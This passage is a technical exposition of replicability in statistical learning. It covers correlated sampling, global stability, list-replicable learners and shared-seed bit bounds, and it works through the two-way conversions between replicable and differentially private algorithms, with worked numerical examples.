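Two parties can beat the bound in special cases, but these don't help with replication. Bavarian and colleagues describe a method by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest for the sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. Two parties with different sets agree half the time instead of a third of the time. The method gives the two parties different instructions, which make them disagree every time if both hold {a, b}. In replication, two teams run the same program on similar data and need their outputs to match.

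So the factor of 2 comes from requiring the method to work for all distributions. A designer who knows more about the output distributions can sometimes avoid it, as with the random grid.

### One reference measure for all samples

The seed has to be independent of the samples, so the shared points must be scattered over the outputs in a way that suits every possible A(S). Scattering them evenly along the real line, for example, fails when A(S) puts half its probability on exactly 0.3, because none of the points will have 0.3 as its candidate.

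Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that there is a single probability distribution M over outputs, called a reference measure, with respect to which every A(S) is absolutely continuous. This means that any event with probability 0 under M also has probability 0 under every A(S). Each A(S) then has a density curve relative to M. The teams use the shared seed to draw candidates according to M, and each team compares the candidates' heights with its own curve.

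If there are countably many outputs, M can give each one positive probability. If the outputs are real numbers and every A(S) has an ordinary density, as with the noise algorithm, M can be any distribution whose density is positive everywhere.

For other outputs, Kalavasis and colleagues construct M when the data come from a countable set. There are then only countably many samples of size n. List them as S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and let

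M = ½·A(S₁) + ¼·A(S₂) + ⅛·A(S₃) + …

If M gives an event probability 0, every term of the sum is 0, so every A(Sᵢ) also gives the event probability 0. M depends on the algorithm and on n but not on the population or anyone's data, so both teams can use it.

This construction fails when there are uncountably many possible data points, such as all real numbers, because the samples can't be put in a list. In 2023, Kalavasis and colleagues said it was an open problem whether correlated sampling with any useful guarantee was possible on general output spaces.

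The question still appears to be open. *Replicable Composition* (2026) defines correlated sampling only for finite sets and uses the same bound of 2d/(1 + d). *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) removes an assumption that the population has finite support, but for learners that meet a relaxed form of replicability, so the result doesn't answer the question about identical outputs.

The reference measure is a sufficient condition, but some replicable algorithms have none. Suppose an algorithm takes a sample of real numbers and uses the seed to draw a threshold t uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9. It reports the value that makes up more than a share t of the sample, or "none" if no value does. For large n this is replicable, because t rarely falls between that value's shares in the two teams' samples. But for every real number x, a sample that contains only x produces the output x with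 certainty. A reference measure would therefore have to give positive probability to every real number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many.

This gap matters little in practice, because every dataset a computer can store is a finite string of bits. There are only countably many such strings, so the equivalence covers all of these datasets.

### Dropping the seed

A second team can reuse a seed only if the first team recorded it, so an algorithm that needs no seed would be more convenient. A deterministic algorithm needs none, because it has only one possible output for each sample. The TV distance between A(S) and A(S') is then 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't, so its expected value is the probability that they differ, and the two definitions become the same condition.

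Almost no useful task has a deterministic algorithm that meets this condition with ρ below ½. One example is estimating a coin's bias p to within 0.1, with a failure probability below ½. Suppose that two teams with no shared seed agree with probability above ½ for every p. Then for each p, some output must have probability above ½, because the probability of agreement is the sum of the squared output probabilities, which can't exceed the largest output probability. Only one output can be this likely, so call it h(p). It must be correct, because the wrong answers together have probability below ½.

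The probability of any particular output is a polynomial in p, so it changes continuously. If h(p) has probability above ½ at one value of p, it still does at nearby values, so h is constant around every point and therefore constant from p = 0 to p = 1. But h(0) must be within 0.1 of 0 and h(1) within 0.1 of 1, so h cannot be constant. Therefore, for some coin, the teams agree at most half the time, however much data they collect. Hopkins and Moran (2025) observe in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that the argument works for any task in which a continuous path of populations joins two populations with no correct answer in common.

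An algorithm's global stability is the probability that two teams agree without a shared seed, for the worst population. Chase and colleagues instead define it as the probability η of the most likely output. An output with probability η only guarantees agreement with probability η², but Hopkins and Moran show that the best achievable values are the same under both definitions. Each team can run the algorithm on many fresh samples and report the most common output. This is almost always one of at most 1/η outputs, and two independent draws from a list that short agree with probability at least η. Hopkins and Moran also remove any private randomness by having each team report the most likely output given its sample.

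For the coin, rounding to a fixed grid gets as close to the ceiling of ½ as desired. With enough tosses, nearly every team reports one of two neighbouring grid points, with probabilities close to q and 1 − q. Two teams therefore report the same point with probability close to q² + (1 − q)², which is never below ½.

### Why harder classes have lower ceilings

Chase and colleagues proved that the ceiling is at most 1/d for a class of classifiers of VC dimension d, so it falls as the class gets richer. Their proof replaces the path of populations with a higher-dimensional family, as the case d = 3 illustrates.

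Suppose the class can label three inputs x₀, x₁ and x₂ in every possible way. Each point (t₁, t₂) in the square [−1, 1]² defines a population that puts probability |t₁|/2 on x₁ and |t₂|/2 on x₂. The label of x₁ is 1 if t₁ is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the label of x₂ depends on t₂ in the same way. The remaining probability goes to x₀ with label 1. For each of these populations, some member of the class fits it perfectly, and the population changes continuously as the point moves around the square.

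Sort the classifiers a learner might output into three groups:

- G₀ contains those that assign 1 to both x₁ and x₂.
- G₁ contains those that assign 0 to x₁.
- G₂ contains those that assign 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

On the edge t₁ = −1, half the population is x₁ with label 0. Every classifier in G₀ gets that half wrong, so an accurate learner almost never outputs one, and Pr[G₀] − Pr[G₁] is at most about 0. On the opposite edge, t₁ = 1, every classifier in G₁ is wrong on half the population, so the difference is at least about 0. Similarly, Pr[G₀] − Pr[G₂] changes sign between t₂ = −1 and t₂ = 1.

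The Poincaré–Miranda theorem, which extends the intermediate value theorem to several dimensions, then gives a point in the square where both differences are zero. At that point each of the three groups has probability 1/3, up to an arbitrarily small error. A single classifier belongs to only one group, so its probability is at most about 1/3. With d inputs there are d groups and d − 1 differences, and the upper bound is 1/d.

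Impagliazzo and colleagues showed how to boost a weakly replicable learner until its runs agree 99% of the time. Global stability, which is defined without a shared seed, can't always be boosted this way. For the class of all labellings of 100 inputs, learners can get arbitrarily close to a global stability of 1% but can never exceed it.

### Short lists of answers

Without a shared seed, the teams can still limit their answers to a short list. Chase and colleagues call a learner list-replicable with list size L if every population has a list of L accurate classifiers that, given enough data, contains the learner's output with probability as close to 1 as desired. The list may depend on the population but not on the sample, and nobody needs to know it.

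They prove that the best global stability for a class is exactly 1/L, where L is the smallest list size that any learner for the class can achieve. It is at least 1/L because a learner whose output almost always falls on a list of L classifiers must output one of them with probability of nearly 1/L or more. It is at most 1/L because any learner with global stability η can be turned into one with a list of at most about 1/η classifiers. The new learner runs the original on many separate batches of data and outputs a classifier that appeared in at least about a share η of the batches and makes few errors on fresh data. At most about 1/η classifiers can appear that often. The best global stability is therefore always 0 or one of the values 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. For example, a class with a learner that reaches 0.31 must also have learners that get arbitrarily close to ⅓.

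*Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) extends this equality to agnostic learning. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) contains a version for a fixed error level, in which global stability η at error ε/3 gives a list of at most 1/η classifiers at error ε.

Some large classes have very short lists. One example is the class of classifiers of the form "1 for everyone older than t", where t has finitely many possible values. A learner that picks the value with the fewest errors on its sample could pick any of many neighbouring values. Chase and colleagues instead go through the values in order and stop at the first one whose sample error rate is below a tolerance that rises slightly at each step. The true error rate falls until it reaches zero, so it crosses the rising tolerance only once. With enough data, sampling noise can shift the stopping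 place by at most one position, so the list has two entries however many values there are.

*Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) applies these alternatives to conformal prediction, which makes a trained model output a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The size of the sets depends on a threshold that each team calibrates on its own held-out data, and with continuous scores two teams never get the same threshold. If they round it up to a fixed grid, nearly every team ends up with one of two neighbouring thresholds. If they use a shared seed to place the grid at random, two teams get the same threshold with probability at least 1 − ρ. This stronger guarantee requires more data. The amount needed grows with 1/ρ², whereas the amount needed with the fixed grid grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ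 is the probability of getting a threshold other than those two.

Even with a shared seed, ρ can't be exactly 0 unless the algorithm ignores its data. Papamichalis and colleagues prove this for conformal prediction, and it follows from a simple argument for any task that has to cover mixtures of populations. If ρ = 0, then for almost every seed the algorithm gives one fixed output on almost every sample from D, and one fixed output on almost every sample from another population D'. When n data points are drawn from an equal mixture of D and D', they all come from D with probability 2^(−n), and all come from D' with the same probability. The algorithm must also give a single output on almost every sample from the mixture, so its outputs for D and D' must be the same.

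### How many shared random bits are enough

The seed in correlated sampling is an endless list of points, but agreement needs far less shared randomness than that. Hopkins and Moran found almost exactly how much. Let η be the best global stability for a task, and let C be the smallest number of shared random bits with which some algorithm solves the task and two teams agree more than half the time. Then, with logarithms to base 2,

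log(1/η) ≤ C ≤ log(1/η) + 1,

and log(1/η) + log(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough for ρ-replicability.

To see why C can't be smaller, suppose that ℓ shared bits give agreement above ½. For any given population, at least one of the 2^ℓ seeds must give agreement above ½, and under that seed some output h has probability above ½. Running the program on many fresh samples with this seed and taking the most common output raises the probability of h to nearly 1. If each team instead picks its own seed at random, it picks this one with probability 2^(−ℓ), so without any shared seed it outputs h with probability nearly 2^(−ℓ) or more. Hence η is at least 2^(−ℓ), and therefore ℓ is at least log(1/η).

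For the upper bound, each team takes an algorithm whose global stability is close to η and runs it on many batches of data to estimate how often each output occurs. The teams use the shared bits to choose one of T closely spaced thresholds just below η. This random threshold serves the same purpose as the random grid in the coin example. Each team then reports the first output, in an order fixed beforehand, whose estimated frequency is above the threshold. They can disagree only if the threshold is very close to the true frequency of some output. About 1/η outputs are frequent enough to come near a threshold, and at least one of them is safely above all the thresholds, so at most 1/η − 1 thresholds can cause disagreement. With T = (1/η − 1)/ρ, rounded up, the chance of choosing one of these is at most ρ.

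For the coin, η is ½, so 100 thresholds are enough for ρ = 0.01, and 7 shared bits are enough to choose among them. A team needs to publish only those 7 bits with its result. There are 128 possible seeds, so a sceptical reader could run the analysis with each one and check whether the published seed gives an unusual answer.

For agnostic classification with an error within α of the best in the class, Hopkins and Moran bound the number of shared bits by a polynomial in the Littlestone dimension plus a multiple of the VC dimension times log(1/α). The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best online learner. If it is infinite, no finite number of shared bits is enough for any α below ½. Their learner has a short seed but needs a lot of data, with a sample complexity exponential in a polynomial of the Littlestone dimension. The known methods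 that need much less data all use correlated sampling, and their seeds grow with the number of classifiers in the class. When Hopkins and Moran wrote, it was an open question whether one learner could have both a short seed and a small sample.

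## From replicable algorithms to differentially private ones

A shared random seed lets separate teams report identical answers. An analyst who holds all the data can use the same effect to protect privacy by splitting the dataset into parts, running the algorithm on each part with the same seed, and publishing only the answer that most of the runs produce.

1. Split the records into k separate blocks, each large enough for the replicable algorithm.
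2. Pick one seed and run the algorithm on every block with that seed. Each block's output counts as one vote.
3. Release the most common output, using a selection rule that adds noise to the vote counts.

Changing one record changes the data in only one block. The other blocks keep the same data and seed, so their outputs stay the same, and at most one of the k votes changes. This is true for every dataset and seed, whether or not the algorithm is replicable and wherever the records came from. Privacy therefore holds for all neighbouring datasets, as the definition requires.

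Replicability makes the result useful. If the blocks are samples from one population and share a seed, most of them vote for the same output, and a little noise can't change which output wins. This would fail if each block had its own seed. For example, when blocks round a coin's share of heads to separately placed random grids, almost every output gets only one vote.

### A private way to pick the winner

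Publishing the winner without noise would not be private, because one record could decide a vote of 31 to 29. The noise can come from a Laplace distribution centered at 0. With scale b, it exceeds any t > 0 with probability ½e^(−t/b), and shifting it by 1 changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^(1/b). For ε up to 1, the following rule is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

- Add separate Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the count of every output that has at least one vote.
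- Discard every output whose noisy count is below T = 1 + (2/ε)·ln(1/δ).
- Release the remaining output with the highest noisy count, or "no answer" if none remains.

The noise scale is set by ε so that shifting one count by 1 changes probabilities by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). Changing one vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so it changes probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε.

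The threshold is needed because of outputs with no votes. The rule never releases such an output, but changing one record might give it its first vote and so a positive probability of release. No factor e^ε can bound this increase, since e^ε times zero is still zero. With the threshold, an output with a single vote is released only if its noise exceeds T − 1. This happens with probability δ/2, which the δ in the definition of differential privacy allows.

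Let ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The noise then has scale 2, and T is 28.6, which we round up to 30. Suppose 60 blocks vote as follows.

| Output | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Above 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | −3.1 | 50.9 | yes |
| B | 4 | +1.6 | 5.6 | no |
| C | 2 | −0.7 | 1.3 | no |

The rule releases A. Its margin over the threshold is 24 votes, or 12 times the noise scale, so noise would prevent A's release only about 3 times in a million.

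If the algorithm is 0.01-replicable, at least 90% of seeds are good, meaning that each block reports a particular reference output with probability at least 90%. With a good seed, the reference output gets at least 48 of the 60 votes with probability 99.4%. Even with 48 votes, the chance that noise removes it or lets another output win is about 1 in 16,000.

Stronger privacy requires more blocks, because k has to grow in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε. Keeping the margin at nine times the noise scale takes about 115 blocks for ε = 0.5. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹² instead takes about 95, fewer because the threshold depends on δ only through its logarithm.

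The method works for any replicable algorithm, but it can use far more samples than necessary. To estimate a coin's bias to within about 0.05, the random grid needs 318,000 tosses per block for ρ = 0.01, or 19 million for 60 blocks. Adding Laplace noise with scale 0.001 to the share of heads in 1,000 tosses gives about the same accuracy, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

Pure privacy (δ = 0) is harder to get from a vote, because every output that could win on some dataset must have a positive probability on all datasets, even those where it gets no votes. A pure selection rule described by Ghazi and colleagues can therefore return an output that trails the winner by a number of votes proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, whereas the threshold rule doesn't depend on that number.

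### The theorem and its failure probability

Bun and colleagues proved a general version for all statistical tasks. Suppose a 0.01-replicable algorithm solves a task with n_R data points and failure probability β. Then for all ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that solves the task with failure probability O(β log(1/β)) and

n_DP ≤ n_R · O( log(1/δ)·log(1/β)/ε + log²(1/β) )

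data points, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. For a fixed β, this is the block size times a multiple of log(1/δ)/ε, the form in which Bun and colleagues summarize the cost. Their selection rule always returns some output, with at most c·log(1/δ)/ε votes fewer than the most common one. They don't give a value for c, so the figure of 60 blocks applies to the threshold rule above and not to the theorem.

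The factors of log(1/β) come from using several seeds. Up to 10% of seeds may be bad, and a bad seed can split the vote however many blocks there are. Ghazi and colleagues had assumed that bad seeds were rarer than the failure probability they wanted, but making an algorithm that replicable can take a lot of data. Bun and colleagues instead give each of several seeds its own group of blocks and count all the votes together. Four independent seeds are all bad with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Good seeds may have different reference outputs, but only one of those outputs needs enough votes to win. Each block still votes only once, so changing one record changes at most one vote.

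The winner must also be correct. Bun and colleagues observe that a wrong output can win only if many blocks vote for it. With 240 blocks and β = 0.1%, the expected number of wrong votes is 0.24, so by Markov's inequality the probability of 20 or more is at most 1.2%. This bound holds even if blocks that share a seed all make the same mistake. With fewer than 20 votes, a wrong output would rarely reach the threshold of 30. Requiring every block to be correct would only bound the failure probability by 24%, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of blocks.

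### From rare agreement to near-certain agreement

*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2020) used the vote before replicability was defined, applying it to globally stable learners. These learners have no shared seed and output one particular accurate classifier with a probability η that may be small. The method runs such a learner on roughly 1/η separate samples, then uses a private histogram, which works much like the threshold rule, to publish a short list of the classifiers that appeared often.

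Some classifiers on the list may be common but inaccurate, since only one is guaranteed to be accurate. A second private step therefore tests the list on fresh data. It uses the exponential mechanism, which here picks each classifier with a probability that rises exponentially with its accuracy.

If η is 1%, getting about 50 votes for the right classifier takes 5,000 blocks, and η can be much smaller. Bun, Livni and Moran built a learner for every class of finite Littlestone dimension d, but as Kalavasis and colleagues restate the result, it only guarantees η = 1/((d + 1)·2^(2^d + 1)). That is about 1 in 2,000 for d = 3 and 1 in 655,000 for d = 4, so for d = 4 the right classifier might not appear even once in hundreds of thousands of runs.

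Ghazi and colleagues removed this overhead with a pseudo-globally stable learner. For almost every shared seed, at least 90% of samples lead to one reference output. They show that with enough voters, this output gets at least 80% of the votes with high probability, which leaves at most 20% for any other output. Their private selection rule returns an output whose vote share is within 10 percentage points of the highest, so the returned output has at least 70% of the votes and must be the reference output. No second private step is needed.

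### Starting from close output distributions

A TV-indistinguishable learner may never give the same output twice. An example is the algorithm that adds random noise to a coin's share of heads. One could first make such a learner replicable by correlated sampling and then hold the vote. For classification, Kalavasis and colleagues use a more direct method, applying correlated sampling to the blocks' output distributions and analysing the resulting votes without first looking for good seeds.

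Suppose the learner is ρ-TV-indistinguishable and, with probability at least 1 − β, its classifier has an error rate of at most α, where α is below ½. If the possible inputs form a countable set and

β < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

then for any positive α' and β' there is an (ε, δ)-differentially private learner whose error rate is at most α + α' with probability at least 1 − β'.

The private learner groups its blocks into batches. For each batch, it draws one set of random points from the reference measure M, and each block uses these points to pick its vote by correlated sampling. Two blocks in a batch disagree with probability at most ρ' = 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so on average at most a fraction ρ' of the votes differ from the first block's vote. That vote is inaccurate with probability at most β. If β + ρ' < 1, which is the condition above, then with positive probability a fixed share of the blocks in the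 batch vote for the same accurate classifier.

For example, with ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, there is at least a 31% chance that at least 63% of a batch's votes go to one accurate classifier. With nineteen batches, the probability that this happens at least once is above 99%. A private histogram then lists the common classifiers in each batch, and the exponential mechanism picks an accurate one.

The direct argument works for less reliable learners than the argument through replicability does. Kalavasis and colleagues give the condition β < (1 − √ρ')² for the argument through replicability. This condition is stricter than the one for the direct argument because the proof needs a good seed whose reference output is also accurate, so it has to allow separately for bad seeds and for disagreement under good ones.

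| ρ | Largest β, direct route | Largest β, through a shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.478 |
| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.329 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.034 |

Even the looser condition excludes learners that mostly ignore their data. A learner that outputs a fixed classifier 95% of the time has ρ = 0.05, but its failure probability can be about 0.95, above the limit of 0.905.

The direct route needs a countable set of inputs because the random points must not depend on the data. Kalavasis and colleagues explain this with a simpler coupling that fails. It draws the first block's output, then matches each other block's output to it as often as that block's distribution allows. Most votes would agree, but changing one record in the first block could change all of them. If the points come from a fixed M instead, changing one record changes one density curve and therefore at most one vote.

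When the inputs are countable, the same M works for every dataset. For uncountable inputs, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using the average of the output distributions in each batch. This average depends on the data, so one record can slightly move the points for every block. They conjecture that the method is still differentially private but do not prove it. The vote with a shared seed needs no reference measure and works for any set of inputs.

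### Protecting everything one person contributes

Differential privacy usually protects one record, but one person may contribute thousands, such as all the messages typed on a phone. User-level privacy requires the output distribution to stay nearly the same when all of one user's records change. A record-level guarantee gives such a user very little protection, because the factor e^ε compounds with each changed record.

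The vote solves this problem if each block consists of one user's records. Changing all of a user's records still changes only one vote, so the same noise and threshold protect everything the user contributed. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, 60 users are enough if the seed is good and each user has the records needed to run a 0.01-replicable algorithm. The users' records must come from the same population for their votes to agree, but the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on this.

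Ghazi and colleagues developed the method for this purpose. For every class of finite Littlestone dimension d, it needs only O(log(1/(δβ))/ε) users, each with a number of records polynomial in d/α, where α is the error allowed. A more complex class requires more records from each user but no more users. Researchers had earlier conjectured, in a different setting, that such a bound was impossible. Ghazi and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently complex classes and small δ, the number of users must grow at least in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε, however many records each user has.

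Their result covers classification, and Bun and colleagues extended it to every statistical task with finitely many possible outputs by first converting an ordinary private algorithm into a replicable one. If the private algorithm needs n records, each user needs about n² log(1/β) records. To keep the failure probability low, they again use several seeds, but now every user votes once per seed. Because one user can then change several votes, each vote gets only a share of the total ε, about a quarter with four seeds. The selection rule therefore needs more noise, and the method needs more users.

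## From differentially private algorithms to replicable ones

Turning a private algorithm into a replicable one is harder than the reverse, because privacy limits the effect of changing one record, while a second team replaces every record. A private count shows why the conversion can still work. Suppose a team tosses a fair coin a million times and publishes the number of heads plus Laplace noise with scale 10,000, which shifts the share of heads by about one percentage point. Changing one toss moves the count by at most 1, so the published count is (0.0001, 0)-differentially private. If a second team tosses the same coin a million times, the two teams' counts differ by only 564 on average before noise is added, and the TV distance between their output distributions averages about 0.028.

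That calculation relies on the output depending only on the count. Other private algorithms can depend on their data in far more complicated ways. Bun and colleagues found an argument that works for every statistical task with finitely many possible outputs. It has four steps:

1. Privacy limits the algorithm's max-information, a measure of how much the output reveals about the sample.
2. Low max-information implies one-way perfect generalization, which means that few outputs are much likelier on the team's own sample than on a typical one.
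3. One-way perfect generalization implies that two teams' output distributions are close in TV distance.
4. Correlated sampling turns close output distributions into identical outputs.

### How much an output reveals about its sample

Let S and S' be independent samples of N records from the same population. An algorithm has β-approximate max-information of at most k bits if, for every population and every set O of pairs of a sample and an output,

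Pr[(S, A(S)) ∈ O] ≤ 2^k · Pr[(S', A(S)) ∈ O] + β.

The output is paired with the sample it came from on the left, and with an unrelated sample on the right. If k and β are both near 0, an observer can hardly tell the two cases apart.

Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors introduced max-information in 2015 to study analysts who reuse their data. Rogers, Roth and colleagues used it to correct p-values in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016). Suppose an analyst uses A(S) to choose a hypothesis and then tests that hypothesis on S. The usual 5% cutoff is no longer valid, because the data helped choose the test. If k = 1 and β = 0.01, a cutoff of (0.05 − 0.01)/2 = 0.02 keeps the probability of a false discovery at 5% or less.

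For a purely private algorithm, Dwork and her co-authors proved that k is at most εN·log₂e, whatever distribution the dataset comes from. With ε = 0.69 and 1,000 coin tosses this comes to about 1,000 bits, which is all the information the tosses contain. They also proved a much better bound for independent records:

k ≤ log₂e · (ε²N/2 + ε√(N·ln(2/β)/2)).

To see where ε² comes from, suppose one record is a fair coin toss, and seeing the output raises an observer's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.55, which is correct given the output. If the toss was heads, the probability of the true result has been multiplied by 1.1, whose natural logarithm is 0.095. If it was tails, the factor is 0.9, with logarithm −0.105. Since heads now has probability 0.55, the average logarithm is 0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105, or about 0.005, which is ε²/2 for ε = 0.1. Over 10,000 such records, the logarithms usually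 add up to about 50, give or take 10, compared with nearly 1,000 if they were all positive.

Rogers and colleagues extended the bound to approximate privacy. They take the records in order and ask how much the output changes the probability of each record, given the ones before it. With δ above 0, a few of these changes can be very large, so a standard bound for sums of bounded terms doesn't apply directly. They show that each logarithm is at most 6ε in size except with small probability, and that its average is still of order ε² when δ is small enough. As Bun and colleagues restate the result, for ε up to ½, δ below ε/15 and any t > 0,

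k ≤ C·N·(ε² + √(δ/ε)) + 6tε√N, with β = e^(−t²/2) + c·N·√(δ/ε),

where C and c are constants. Since β contains the term N√(δ/ε), the bound is useful only if δ is well below ε/N².

The proof requires independent records. If the records depend on one another, the output can reveal a lot about one record through what it reveals about the others. Rogers and colleagues note that no comparable bound holds for approximate privacy and arbitrary data. They also show that two analyses of one dataset can break the bound even when the records start out independent. In their construction, one algorithm publishes a short message about the data, and an approximately private algorithm then uses this message to produce an output from which an observer can reconstruct the entire dataset. Given the message, the records are no longer independent. Replication avoids this problem because the second team draws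 a fresh sample.

### Perfect generalization

*Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2016) introduced perfect generalization because ordinary generalization can be lost when an algorithm's output is processed further. A classifier can have nearly the same error rate on the sample and the population, yet contain the whole training set in coded form. Anyone who decodes the training set can then build another classifier that fits the sample perfectly and fails on the population. Perfect generalization rules this out by requiring that someone who knew only the population could produce almost the same distribution of outputs.

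Formally, an algorithm is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing if every population D has a reference distribution P_D such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample S, every event E satisfies

e^(−ε)·(P_D(E) − δ) ≤ Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε·P_D(E) + δ.

Bun and colleagues introduced the one-way version, which keeps only the right-hand inequality. It prevents an event from becoming much more likely on the team's own sample, but does not separately limit how much less likely the event can become.

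Cummings and colleagues proved that pure privacy implies the two-way property, but with a parameter about √N times the original ε. They also showed that this loss is unavoidable. In the private count, a difference of 564 heads changes the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(564/10,000), or about 1.06. The typical difference grows in proportion to √N, and so does the exponent if ε stays fixed. Cummings and colleagues left approximate privacy as an open case, which Bun and colleagues approached through max-information.

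Suppose an algorithm has β-approximate max-information of at most k bits, and let P_D be the distribution of its outputs when both the sample and the seed are random. Call an output "bad" for a sample if that sample makes it at least 2^(2k) times as likely as it is under P_D. Let p be the probability that a team's output is bad for its own sample, and q the probability that it is bad for an unrelated one. Then q is at most p/2^(2k), because an unrelated sample's output follows P_D. The bound on max-information gives p ≤ 2^k·q + β. Combining the two gives p ≤ p/2^k + β, and therefore

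p ≤ β/(1 − 2^(−k)).

Let β̂ be the square root of this bound. By Markov's inequality, for all but a β̂ fraction of samples, the algorithm produces a bad output with probability at most β̂. For these samples, every event E satisfies Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ 2^(2k)·P_D(E) + β̂. The algorithm is therefore (β̂, 2k, β̂)-one-way perfectly generalizing. If k is of order ρ and β is of order ρ³, all three parameters are of order ρ.

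### From one-way closeness to identical outputs

The one-way condition is enough to bound TV distance. For ε up to 1, e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε, so the probability of any event under A(S) is at most 2ε + δ higher than under P_D. Applying this bound to the event's complement shows that the probability is also at most 2ε + δ lower. So A(S) is within TV distance 2ε + δ of P_D for all but a fraction β of samples.

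Each team now samples from its own output distribution by correlated sampling, using the shared seed. Bun and colleagues show that the resulting program is 4(β + 2ε + δ)-replicable. It is as accurate as the private algorithm.

The conversion requires a finite set of possible outputs because it uses correlated sampling. An algorithm that reports a number between 0 and 1 can easily meet this requirement, since the designer can round its output to a fine grid without weakening the privacy guarantee. The requirement is more restrictive for classifiers on an infinite set of inputs. Bun and colleagues note that the reference measure of Kalavasis and colleagues extends the conversion to infinitely many outputs if the data come from a countable set.

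Bun and colleagues also suggest a problem on which the conversion might fail for infinite output spaces. Each data point is a list of items, at least one item appears in a large share of the lists, and the task is to name an item that appears often. A private algorithm can do this for items from any set. For a finite set, they give a replicable algorithm whose sample size is polylogarithmic in the list length. For an infinite set, the replicable method they cite needs a sample size polynomial in the list length, and they ask whether this exponential increase is necessary.

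Replicable algorithms can also be converted into ones that satisfy two-way perfect generalization. A ρ-replicable algorithm satisfies the two-way condition with ε = 0 and β and δ of order ρ, but reducing ρ to a tiny δ multiplies the sample size by about 1/δ². Bun and colleagues instead run a moderately replicable algorithm with about log(1/δ) different seeds, each on many samples. They record the most common output for each seed and choose among these with the exponential mechanism, using the counts as scores. This multiplies the sample size by about 1/ε² times powers of log(1/ε) and log(1/δ). For finite output spaces, this settles the question that Cummings and colleagues left open.

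### Why the sample size is squared

The steps so far require ε√N to be small. A typical private algorithm has a constant ε such as 0.5 or 1, so someone has to strengthen its privacy first. The simplest way is to collect N records and run the algorithm on a random n of them. As with TV stability, this dilutes the influence of each record, and the privacy parameters become

ε' = (n/N)·(e^ε − 1) and δ' = (n/N)·δ.

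Accuracy doesn't suffer, because a random subset of N independent records is itself a sample of n independent records.

For constant ε, ε' is about n/N. The main terms in the bound on max-information are then ε'²N = n²/N and ε'√N = n/√N. Both are small only if N is well above n². To get a ρ of the desired order, Bun and colleagues take ε' = ρ/√(8N·ln(1/ρ)), which corresponds to N = 8n²·ln(1/ρ)/ρ². The original δ must also be small, about 1/n⁴ or less in their general lemma. They describe the overall increase in sample size as near-quadratic, and it can't be much smaller in general.

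The table applies the bound for pure privacy and independent records, with β = 10⁻⁸, to a purely private algorithm with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.69. At this ε, e^ε − 1 is about 1.

| Records collected, N | ε' after subsampling | ε'²N | Bound on max-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (no subsampling) | 0.69 | 480 | 444 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 117 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 100 million | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
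| 10 billion | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 | 0.045 |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0045 |

At N = n², or one million records, ε'²N falls to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits, but replicability requires a small fraction of a bit. With these constants, the lemmas guarantee that two runs disagree at most half the time with 10 billion records, and at most 6.4% of the time with a trillion.

The lemmas are useful for showing how the required sample size grows with n, but their constants are far too loose for choosing one in practice. In the private count of a million tosses, ε√N is 0.1, the same as in the row for 100 million records. The lemmas give no guarantee at that value, but the actual TV distance is 0.028, so with correlated sampling the teams would disagree only about 5% of the time.

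### A route through the Littlestone dimension

For classification, Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same implication using only the existence of a private learner, without running it. Its existence implies that the class of classifiers is simple enough for a different learner to learn replicably.

They start from a theorem that Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019. Suppose a class has a private learner that uses n examples, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/(n² log n), and whose error rate and failure probability are both slightly below ½. Then the Littlestone dimension d of the class is finite, and n is at least a constant times log* d. Here log* d is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from d, to reach 1 or below. It is 4 when d is 65,536 and only 5 when d is 2^65,536, which has nearly 20,000 digits.

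From there, Kalavasis and colleagues build a replicable learner in three stages.

1. Run the globally stable learner of Bun, Livni and Moran, which exists whenever d is finite, on many separate batches.
2. List the classifiers whose frequency exceeds a random threshold set by the shared seed.
3. Estimate the error rate of each classifier on the list, round the estimates to random grids that both teams share, and output the classifier with the lowest rounded estimate.

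The teams share the seed only in the last two stages. The globally stable learner uses fresh randomness on each batch, which is allowed because sharing the whole seed can only make agreement more likely.

Stage 1 needs an extremely large number of examples. With a permitted error of 0.1, a single run of the globally stable learner uses 655,360 examples for d = 1 and about 1.3 billion for d = 2, and finding the right classifier takes many runs. Later learners need far fewer. They output a list of classifiers on each batch, and the same accurate classifier appears in at least about 1/d of these lists. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a method of Ghazi and colleagues to obtain a TV-indistinguishable learner for countable classes. Its sample size is polynomial in d. Bun and colleagues give a replicable learner that needs about d¹²/(α²ρ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the permitted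 error.

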